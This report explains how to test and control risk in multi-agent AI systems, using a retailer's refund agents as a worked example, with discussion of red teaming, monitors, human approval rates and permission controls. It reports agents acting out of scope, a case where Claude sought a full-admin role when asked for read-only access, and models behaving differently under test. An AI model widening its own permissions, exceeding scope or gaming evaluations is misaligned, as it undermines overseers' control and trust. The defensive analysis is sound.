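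The simulated agents need the same instructions, tools and settings as the live ones, because even a new tool or a reworded instruction in effect creates a different agent. The environment is harder to copy, since invented customers may write clearer emails than real ones. To allow for this, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulation's failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. If 0.2% of simulated refunds were wrong and the retailer chose a factor of five, it would plan for 1% of real refunds to be wrong. The retailer has to use its judgement in choosing the factor, as the guide has no formula for it.

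Observational data includes logs of agents' actions, their messages to one another and their stored notes. People can read this text fairly reliably but slowly. A separate language model, called an LLM judge, can read far more of it but makes mistakes, so Reid and colleagues advise checking the judge against a sample that people have labelled. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 daily refunds are wrong, and a judge catches 80% of those but also flags 1% of the correct ones. It would flag 16 wrong refunds and about 20 correct ones. A manager who relied on the number of flags would estimate the error rate at 1.8%, nearly double the true figure, and would still miss four wrong refunds.

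An error rate also needs a baseline for comparison. Reid and colleagues suggest human teams, a single agent doing the same work, and the system's own earlier results. If employees used to get 0.8% of refunds wrong, an agent with a 1% error rate adds only four wrong refunds a day. But if one agent could do the whole job with half the errors, the retailer should ask whether it needs four.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A red team might give two agents contradictory goals, withhold information from one of them, or add an agent that malfunctions. This can uncover serious failures that might never occur in an ordinary simulation, but it doesn't measure how often they happen in normal use. If 10 of the team's 50 planted emails obtain a refund, the retailer knows that about a fifth of such attacks work, but not how many customers will try one. Reid and colleagues add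 that the red team should be independent of the developers, who have deadlines to meet, or have its own incentive to find real problems.

### Why the results should agree

Reid and colleagues organise their advice around validity, which is whether an assessment measures what it is supposed to measure and supports the conclusions people draw from it. A test of the refund agent could fall short by leaving out an important situation, such as a claim from a customer with two accounts, or by counting closed claims when the retailer cares about correct ones. The agent might also do well in the sandbox and badly with real customers. The retailer should also consider what would happen if managers relied on a test that turned out to be wrong.

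Different methods are likely to miss different things, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a good result from one. If 0.5% of refunds were wrong in the simulation and 0.6% in the pilot, the retailer could have some confidence in an estimate of about 0.5%. If the pilot's error rate were 3% instead, the simulation might have left out a common kind of claim. Reid and colleagues advise investigating such a disagreement before moving to the next stage.

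Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a weakness. If testers use the same LLM judge to mark both a simulation and a pilot, both results will miss any kind of error the judge can't recognise. The two estimates might then agree closely and both be too low.

### Planting a known error

Fault injection means planting a known error in a system and measuring how far it spreads. Researchers used it in the laboratory studies of cascading failure, and a company can use it on a copy of its own systems.

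Reid and colleagues explain how to test for the cascade in their supply chain example, where an agent reads "10.5K" as "105K". Testers would first give the forecasting agent numbers in different formats, such as "105K", "105,000" and "105.000,00", and measure how often it misreads each one. They would then plant the wrong forecast in a sandbox and add up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and transport to get what Reid and colleagues call the "financial amplification factor" of a single error. Finally, they would show the resulting plans to a supply chain manager and time how long it takes to trace the problem back to the forecast.

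The retailer could use a similar test to find out what happens when the intake agent gives the wrong reason for a return:

1. Testers run all four agents on a week of past claims in the sandbox.
2. They restore the starting point and run the week again, but change the reason on 40 returns from "changed mind" to "broken".
3. They compare the refunds, daily reports and stock orders from the two runs.
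4. They record which check stopped the error, if any did, and how long staff took to find the cause.
5. They repeat both runs several times, because the agents may order different amounts even without a planted error.

Planting errors separates the chance that an error occurs from the chance that it spreads, and it reduces the testing needed. Suppose testers plant 50 wrong reasons in claims, one at a time, and 30 of them lead to a wrong stock order. The chance of spreading is then about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If past claims show that the intake agent gets 2% of reasons wrong, about 1.2% of claims (2% × 60%) should lead to a wrong order. Without planting errors, the testers would need about 2,500 claims to see 50 wrong reasons.

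The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because agents may reject an absurd number but accept a plausible one. The retailer's own logs are therefore a good source of errors, although they record only those that someone has noticed.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the refund agent handles 300 test claims without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% at a failure rate of 1%, and smaller at higher rates. The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%.

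For n clean runs, the limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong refunds a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 280 |
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

In *EAIR*, the repaired credit workflow ran 20 times without a failure, which is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. If the retailer wants to apply a safety factor to a simulation with no failures, it should multiply the upper limit rather than the observed rate, since any multiple of zero is zero. One failure in 300 runs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

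The rule is easy to misuse because test runs are often not independent. Suppose testers use 30 emails ten times each. If the agent's success depends almost entirely on the email, 300 clean runs provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the limit is about 10%. The testers need more varied emails to lower it.

Estimating the likelihood of rare disasters from repeated runs is impractical. The agent pays about 730,000 refunds a year, so the retailer would need about 2.2 million clean runs to show that a particular failure happens less than once a year. Reid and colleagues caution against treating a failure's absence from tests as evidence that it won't happen, and recommend adversarial tests for rare failures instead of more runs under normal conditions.

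### From a failure rate to a loss

For an error that doesn't spread, the retailer can estimate the loss by multiplying five numbers:

loss = refunds per day × error rate × cost per error × days until discovery × share of the money not recovered

After 300 clean runs, an error rate of 1% is still possible. At that rate, the retailer would make an average of 20 wrong refunds a day, which would cost $1,200 a day at $60 each. If staff took 30 days to find the problem and the retailer recovered nothing, it would lose $36,000.

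The retailer can change one input at a time to see which matter most. The table starts from an error rate of 1%, discovery after seven days and no recovery, which gives a loss of $8,400. The ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Plausible range | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Days until discovery | 1 to 30 | $1,200 to $36,000 |
| Error rate | 0.1% to 1% | $840 to $8,400 |
| Cost per error | $40 to $100 | $5,600 to $14,000 |
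| Share not recovered | 50% to 100% | $4,200 to $8,400 |
| Refunds per day | 1,800 to 2,200 | $7,560 to $9,240 |

Halving any input halves the loss, but some inputs are much more uncertain than others. The retailer already knows how many refunds it pays, so a more exact count would hardly change the estimate. It would learn more by first finding out how long errors typically go unnoticed, and then testing more claims to estimate the error rate more precisely.

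The damage from an error depends partly on whether it can be reversed. A mistaken refund may be easier to recover if the retailer discovers it early, because a customer who would willingly return the money the next day may have spent it a month later. If the agent sends someone's private address to a stranger, the retailer can't undo the disclosure. The retailer should estimate this kind of harm separately, because including it in an average cost per error would hide the fact that it is irreversible.

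The formula can greatly underestimate the cost of an error that spreads. In the earlier example of mislabelled returns, the loop through the daily report pushed unwanted orders from 40 kettles a day towards 80. If each kettle costs the retailer $30, the first day's orders cost $1,200, the same as the wrong refunds. After 30 days the retailer would have bought 2,320 unwanted kettles for $69,600, compared with $36,000 without the loop. It might recover some of that money by selling or returning the kettles.

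Correlated errors can make the worst day much more expensive without changing the average daily cost. If an agent makes 20 independent errors a day, those errors cost about $1,200 every day. Another agent might make no errors on 99 days out of 100 and get all 2,000 refunds wrong on the remaining day, perhaps because of a faulty update. It also averages 20 errors a day, but its bad day costs $120,000. Testers who ran 300 claims through this second agent on a randomly chosen day would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong.

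Correlation also makes reviews less effective. Using the earlier figures for two reviewing agents, about 21 wrong refunds would get through in a month if the agents shared a weakness, compared with six if their mistakes were independent. Managers therefore need an estimate for a bad day as well as an average.

### Scoring risks on a grid

Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by scoring each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They multiply the two scores, or look up the pair on a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that these matrices were popular in fields from terrorism risk analysis to highway construction, but that little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

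Suppose the retailer defines its scores carefully:

| Score | Likelihood: times a year | Impact: cost each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under $100 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | $100 to $1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 4 | 10 to 100 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 5 | Over 100 | Over $100,000 |

At an error rate of 1%, wrong refunds happen 7,300 times a year and cost $60 each. They score 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, a product of 5. If a mistaken bulk order for stock costs $9,000 and happens three times every two years, it scores 3 for both likelihood and impact, a product of 9. The retailer would deal with the stock orders first, although they cost $13,500 a year and the refunds cost $438,000.

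The scores are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. A 5 for likelihood is not five times as frequent as a 1, so multiplying it by another score has no clear meaning. Adding would make more sense because each step represents a factor of ten, but the two risks would tie at 6. The grid also loses information that no calculation on the scores can recover, since 101 and 7,300 errors a year both score 5. Two risks with the same pair of scores can differ almost a hundredfold in annual cost.

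Cox showed that such problems are widespread. In Talbot's (2018) summary of the argument, a matrix can seldom show reliably which of two randomly chosen hazards is worse. Cox proved that a matrix's ranking reflects an underlying quantitative ranking only if the matrix meets certain conditions. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on the mathematics, describes a widespread belief that matrices do this in general. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the scores with ranges of real quantities and probability distributions.

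Talbot accepts most of these findings but still defends the matrix. He argues that it keeps a workshop focused, gives some consistency, and starts discussions that can be more useful than the rating. He also objects that critics study poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information people put into them, which isn't how people use them.

This is a reasonable argument for holding the workshop but a weaker one for relying on the score. The retailer's grid ranked the two risks in the wrong order even though its definitions were precise and its inputs were accurate. A retailer that likes the grid could use it to organise the discussion, and write an annual cost range beside each risk before deciding what to fix first.

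### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP is developing a more elaborate score, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of software weaknesses from 0 to 10, and adds points for features that could make a weakness more dangerous in an agent:

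AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools, memory and links to other agents. T is 0.5 if an attack is theoretical, 0.97 if it has been demonstrated, and 1 if it is already happening. M is 1 if the organisation has weak protection or none, 0.83 if it has partial protection, and 0.67 if it has strong protection.

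In OWASP's example of a cascading failure, an attacker sends a customer service agent a message that causes errors in the agents after it. The weakness has a CVSS score of 7.1 and the features total 8. With T at 0.97 and no protection, the result is 7.1 + 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 9.4, which OWASP classes as critical (9.0 or above).

OWASP warns that equal differences between AIVSS scores don't represent equal differences in harm. It tells users not to average scores, and to treat those in the same severity band as equivalent. This is good advice, but the formula itself adds ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the total, which is the same kind of arithmetic that caused problems on the grid. Small differences in judgement can also change the severity band. If an assessor scored three of the ten features half a point lower, the cascade's score would fall from 9.4 (critical) to 8.9 (high).

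The bands are also too broad to rank serious risks. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are rated critical and the other three high. An agent that shuts off a city's water supply scores 9.2, and a deepfake used to extort money from one chief executive scores 9.3. Under OWASP's advice, a company should treat the two as equally severe.

The formula leaves out most of what determines the refund agent's losses. It has no input for the number of refunds, the error rate or the days until discovery, so the score could be the same whether the agent paid 20 refunds a day or 20,000. Strong protection can lower the score by at most 33%, even if it prevents 99% of the losses. OWASP calls that limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work. AIVSS scores weaknesses, so it is also a poor fit for an honest mistake such as a mislabelled kettle.

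The system is more useful for showing why a risk is high. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal. The underlying weakness scores only 2.1, but the agent's features raise the total to 7.1. OWASP concludes that the company should limit the agent's autonomy, memory or tools instead of concentrating on the weakness. The retailer could use the ten features as a list of things to reduce and still estimate its losses in dollars.

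### Why test rates may not hold in use

An agent's error rate can change when the mix of cases changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.2% of written claims wrong, but 3% of claims that depend on a photograph. If a tenth of the test claims include photographs, the overall rate is about 0.5%. If half of the claims after Christmas include photographs, the rate rises to 1.6%. Measuring the rate separately for each kind of claim would let the retailer predict this increase.

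Small changes in wording or layout can also affect test results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each task had four similar versions, and each model attempted every version six times. On one task, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11 in 324. A tester who left that version out would have concluded that the task was nearly solved.

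The same study shows that a model's accuracy on a single try can overstate its consistency. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a task correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The average estimate for those five models was 86%.

The 86% describes 16 answers together, so it does not mean that a refund agent built on one of these models would get 14% of claims wrong. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. The retailer might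 fix an occasional error by running the claim again, but not a consistent one.

The rates may not apply to ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so everyday questions should be easier. The models also answered without tools, so the results exclude many of the ways an agent can go wrong. But 73% of the wrong answers involved mistakes in reading images, so a retailer whose agent judges photographs of cracked kettles should test that ability separately.

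A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. A sandbox can contain clues, such as a customer called "Test User" or an account with no past orders. The measured error rate will be too low if these clues make the agent more cautious, and too high if they make it more careless. The retailer can check by running the same claims once with obvious test details and once with realistic ones. Anthropic made a similar comparison after one of its security incidents, but it covered one model in an unusual task, so the retailer can't use the result to predict how its refund agent would respond.

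Updates and changes to an agent's settings can also make a test out of date. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when the researchers reduced how much it reasoned before answering. A retailer that tested its agent on the highest setting and then chose a lower one to save money could be using a much less reliable agent than the one it tested.

Sometimes the supplier changes the model. Kelly and colleagues had used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions, but Google retired it before the main tests and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If this happened to the retailer after 300 clean runs, those runs would have tested a model that its refund agent no longer used.

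## Which controls lower the risk, and when must the assessment be redone?

A supplier can replace the model behind the refund agent overnight, so the retailer needs controls that still work when the agent's behaviour changes. Most of the useful ones are ordinary business controls that predate AI agents. They reduce risk in different ways, and the retailer can test each one.

| Control | What it changes | How to check that it works |
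|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent's reach | Try a forbidden action from the agent's account |
| Passing on the requester's permissions | Reach through other agents | Ask for data that the requester may not see |
| Shared limits enforced by software | The combined effect of several agents | Make payments through two agents that together exceed the limit |
| Independent checks at handoffs | The chance that the next agent accepts an error | Plant known errors and count how many get through |
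| Circuit breaker | How many errors occur before the system stops | Trigger it in a copy of the systems |
| Backups the agent can't delete | Reversibility | Restore one and time it |
| Reconciliation of records | Time to detection | Plant a mismatch and see when staff find it |

### Limiting what agents can do

For the refund agent, least privilege means removing the right to edit customer records. The retailer could also replace the agent's permanent password with a credential that software issues for each claim, which would open only that customer's order and expire after 15 minutes. If the credential ended up in a customer's notes, it would probably be useless by the time another agent found it, unlike the token in the PocketOS case.

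The main drawback is that legitimate work stops when someone has left out a permission. If 1% of claims have mismatched names, staff would have to correct 20 records a day, an hour's work at three minutes each. Companies are often reluctant to accept this disruption. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

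An agent should not be able to widen permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it.

Narrow accounts are not enough if one agent can ask another for help. The software should attach the customer's identity to each request that the intake agent passes on, because the agents could leave it out if they had to write it into their messages. The order database should then check what that customer may see. This approach worked in the staff enquiry workflow that Ma and colleagues repaired, and the employee still got an answer in all 20 runs. However, every system along the path has to support the check, including products the retailer buys.

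Software outside the agents should also enforce the limits they share. Suppose a customer has already received $250 in refunds against a quarterly limit of $300. If two agents look up that total at the same moment, each could pay another $50, bringing the total to $350. The payment system therefore has to process each customer's refunds one at a time, which may slow it down slightly.

### Stopping errors and undoing them

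A check at a handoff lowers the chance that the next agent accepts an error. In the earlier formula for spreading errors, a fault with three dependents and a 30% chance of acceptance led to ten faults on average, including the first. Halving the chance of acceptance would reduce the average to about 1.8. Removing one of the three dependents instead would reduce it to 2.5, and might be easier if nobody needs that connection.

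The check must use information that the previous agent did not write. For example, a program could compare the refund total in the daily report with the payment system's total. Checks cause delays and false alarms, so the retailer should count both the errors the checks catch and the correct reports they reject.

Anthropic built a circuit breaker into Claude Code, its coding agent. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, a person has to approve its actions again. A circuit breaker can also interrupt legitimate work, so the retailer should decide in advance who may restart the agent. A sensible rule is that anyone on duty can stop the agent but only its owner can restart it.

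Backups make some damage reversible if the agent's account can't delete them. They take storage space and staff time, and records made since the last backup can still be lost. If the retailer backed up its records hourly, it could lose the details of about 83 refunds. Restoring a database doesn't recover money or private information that has already left the company.

Reconciliation means comparing records that different people or systems keep, such as payments, orders and parcels received. It catches errors that look correct in any one record. However, it can be slow. For example, the retailer can't check a claim that a kettle is broken until the parcel arrives.

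### How well people check agents' requests

Many organisations rely on a person to approve an agent's actions, but Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the command had no effect. They stopped only 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

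An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding a person after it would have helped very little, because the testers stopped only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. This was well below the testers' overall rate, so some commands may have been hard for both the testers and the check to recognise.

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it has since made the default. The testers risked nothing of their own, and people might be more careful with their employer's live database. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

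People did better in a study of everyday tasks, but still let many unrequested actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time.

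Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. It still suggests that a policy made up mostly of "ask" rules leaves most decisions until later, when people may make them badly.

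### What a reviewer needs to know

Approval requests often leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not make the effects clear, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

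*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval requests help. In its example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file and what the user allowed.

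They compared several kinds of request with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

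More information clearly helped, but it slowed the volunteers down and led them to reject more safe requests. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than an employee who sees one bad request in a hundred.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have found the errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible tests. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

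The retailer should therefore test its reviewers. It could add 50 harmless false requests over a month and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject ten, their catch rate is about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. These tests might also keep reviewers alert, though perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

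### Saving approval for costly or irreversible actions

Reviewing every refund would probably cost more than it saved. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, each wrong refund costs $60, and reviewers catch 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The average review would save about 8 cents, but a one-minute review at $20 an hour would cost 33 cents. Even a reviewer who caught half of the errors would save only 30 cents per review. With the same error and catch rates, reviewing a $9,000 stock order would save about $12 on average.

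*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a process in which software first refuses prohibited actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. At the returns desk, the software could refuse a second refund for the same item and allow ordinary refunds of up to $100. A person would decide on larger refunds, unusually large stock orders, and claims that follow a recent change of address. If this produced 40 requests a day, a reviewer could spend three minutes on each and finish in two hours. Reviewing every refund for one minute would take more than 33 hours.

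The sorting can go wrong. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by what they could do, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The retailer should base important limits on facts that ordinary software can check, such as the amount of money or the number of kettles.

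Reducing the number of requests won't by itself make reviewers reliable, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Each request should also show the relevant history, such as "this customer has already received a replacement kettle". In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making clear whether an action is reversible and distinguishing what an agent may do from what the user intended.

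People may also give more thought to plans than to single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect preferences rather than safety concerns. Even so, a manager may be more useful approving a change to the refund rules than approving 2,000 payments one by one.

### The returns desk after three controls

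Suppose the retailer has removed the refund agent's right to edit records and now adds three more controls:

1. The payment system enforces shared limits. It rejects a refund if the customer has already received a refund or replacement for the item, or if the customer's total would exceed $300 a quarter. Tests with planted errors show that this stops half of the wrong refunds.
2. A circuit breaker stops the agent's payments if the payment system rejects ten refunds in a batch of 100.
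3. Warehouse staff record the condition of each returned item, and a program compares it with the claim. This reveals wrong refunds and wrong reasons after seven days instead of 30.

The table applies these assumptions to the earlier estimates, with no money recovered.

| Failure | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets 1% of refunds wrong | $36,000 | $4,200 |
| The intake agent labels 40 returns a day as "broken" by mistake | $69,600 | $14,400 |
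| A faulty update makes every refund wrong for a day | $120,000 | About $600 |

In the first row, ten wrong refunds of $60 each still get through every day for seven days. In the second, the retailer has ordered about 481 unwanted kettles by the time it finds the problem. In the third, the payment system rejects about half of the refunds, so by the tenth rejection it has handled about 20 claims and paid about ten of them.

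The threshold of ten is a compromise. On a normal day, the limits might reject 20 refunds, or one in every 100, of which ten are wrong and ten are valid. A threshold of three would then stop payments once or twice a day by chance, while a threshold of ten would almost never do so. Staff would need about an hour a day to review the 20 rejected refunds.

Managers now compare the residual risk with the limits they set beforehand. If their limit were $10,000 for any one of these failures, the cost of the mislabelled returns would still exceed it. The retailer could remove stock orders from the daily report, so that its own orders no longer look like demand. The mistake would then cost $8,400, for 40 kettles a day over seven days.

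The $600 is the least certain figure, because it assumes the payment system rejects half of the bad refunds. A faulty update might instead cause errors that pass every limit, so the circuit breaker would not activate. A cap on total payments might not help either, because 2,000 wrong refunds could add up to a normal day's $120,000. If the fault lasted until the parcels arrived a week later, the retailer would lose $840,000. Checking five randomly chosen refunds an hour would take about two hours of work a day and could limit the loss to roughly $5,000.

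None of the three controls stops the refund agent from sending one customer's address to another. To prevent this, the retailer needs the database to check the requester's permissions.

### Changes that reopen the assessment

These estimates apply only to the system the retailer assessed. The retailer should revisit the assessment after any of five kinds of change, although a small change may require repeating only part of it.

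| Change | Example | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A developer lets the refund agent message couriers. | Work out its reach again, including who could receive private data. |
| New permission | The finance team raises the payment limit to $250. | Update its reach, the shared limits and the loss estimate. |
| New model version | The supplier replaces the language model. | Repeat the tests, and check which agents now share a model. |
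| New connection | The website starts using the daily figures. | Update the map and test how far a planted error spreads. |
| New use | The service team sends address changes to the refund agent. | Rewrite the intended scope and repeat the whole assessment. |

An incident should also reopen the assessment, and so should a large increase in the number of refunds.

Suppliers may change a model without telling their customers. To detect this, the retailer could run the same 50 test claims every morning in a copy of its systems. If the agent normally gets 1% wrong and its errors are independent, four or more errors in one morning would happen by chance less than once a year, so they would be a good reason to investigate.

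Putting an expiry date on permissions helps with changes that nobody reports. The retailer could make the refund agent's permissions expire after six months unless its owner renews them, and require a reassessment of the whole desk before each renewal. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that only 34.2% of organisations check an agent's authorisation when it tries to act. The rest rely on periodic reviews or on permissions that nobody revisits, so an agent can keep its access after its job has ended.

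### Finding gradual scope creep in the logs

Logs can reveal gradual scope creep if someone compares the permissions an agent has with the ones it uses. Suppose the retailer had never removed the refund agent's extra permissions, and its logs showed this:

| Permission | Within intended scope? | Uses in January | Uses in July | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay refunds | Yes | 62,000 | 62,000 | Keep it |
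| Cancel orders | No | 0 | 0 | Remove it |
| Edit customer records | No | 12 | 1,900 | Investigate |

The retailer can remove the agent's right to cancel orders with little disruption, after checking that no rare but legitimate task depends on it. The agent's edits to records need more investigation. It may have changed 12 records in January to get refunds through, whereas by July staff may have started sending it address changes. To tell these apart, the retailer can check whether each run began with a refund claim or a request to change an address.

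The retailer should compare each month's logs with the approved assessment as well as with the previous month's logs. If edits rose by 5% a month, they would be up by about 80% after a year without triggering an alarm set at a 10% monthly rise.

Counting permissions won't catch every problem. If the refund agent split one large refund into two, it would use only a permission it was meant to have. If it used a password it had found, the action might appear only in the warehouse system's logs. The retailer therefore needs logs from the systems that receive the agent's requests, and it should store them where the agents can't edit them.

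Some evidence suggests that permissions do grow this way. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. These are individual users' settings, so business agents may differ. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a lasting preference. A rule created for those reasons may still last for months.

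### Who decides and who checks

Nandakumara recommends that the business leader who approved the agent's use own the outcome, and that the head of security own the limits on its access and the means of stopping it. He argues that a company shouldn't run an agent whose owner it can't name. At the retailer, the head of finance could own the refund agent. The operations director, who can change all four agents, would own the risks that arise between them.

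The owner shouldn't be the only person who checks the assessment. A finance manager with a target for fast refunds has a reason to accept weak evidence that the agent is safe. Someone from internal audit or risk management should repeat a few tests, read a sample of logs and be able to suspend the agent's permissions. In a small company, a manager from another department could do this.

In practice, ownership is often unclear. Woollacott's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a survey in which only 9% of respondents named the team that manages identities and access as the primary owner. Only 33% reported removing or changing an agent's access policies in real time, while 49% reported disabling identities or revoking tokens, which also stops an agent but may interrupt its legitimate work.

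Suppliers can't take over this responsibility, but the retailer can ask them for information and put the important answers in the contract:

- Which language model does the product use, and can we keep the current version while we test a new one?
- How much notice will you give before adding a tool, a permission or another agent?
- Can we give each agent its own account, with credentials that expire?
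- Which actions do you log, and can we export the logs?
- How do we stop the agent, and what happens to unfinished work?
- Can the agent, or anyone using its credentials, delete our backups?
- What did you test, how many times, and which failures did you find?

The last question is more useful than asking whether the product is safe. A supplier that reports three failures in 300 varied test claims gives the retailer something specific to check, which an assurance like "Our agent follows industry best practice" does not.

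### How many organisations use these controls

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many organisations have some of these controls but few have a complete set. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey that EY conducted with Oxford Economics. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders said that agents could make or approve material decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. Organisations with connected controls were more likely to report greater savings, but this doesn't show that the controls save money, because well-run organisations may be better at both controlling agents and cutting costs.

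Least privilege also seems to be uncommon. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 33% of organisations use it for agents. The figure comes from a survey of 202 IT and security leaders at large organisations, published by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates and the security company Cequence Security. In the same survey, 65% had seen agents act outside their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

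A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 68% of organisations review agents' permissions and 59% clearly document their purpose. Only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents, so old credentials may remain active. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents require human approval, 24% a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically, according to The Paypers. Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents, commissioned the survey.

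Companies may be becoming more cautious about removing people from decisions. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports on VentureBeat's own surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% allowed some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month could partly reflect differences in who answered each survey.

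Security companies benefit from alarming survey results, and respondents may not know what their own agents do. Results also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz describes, 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.
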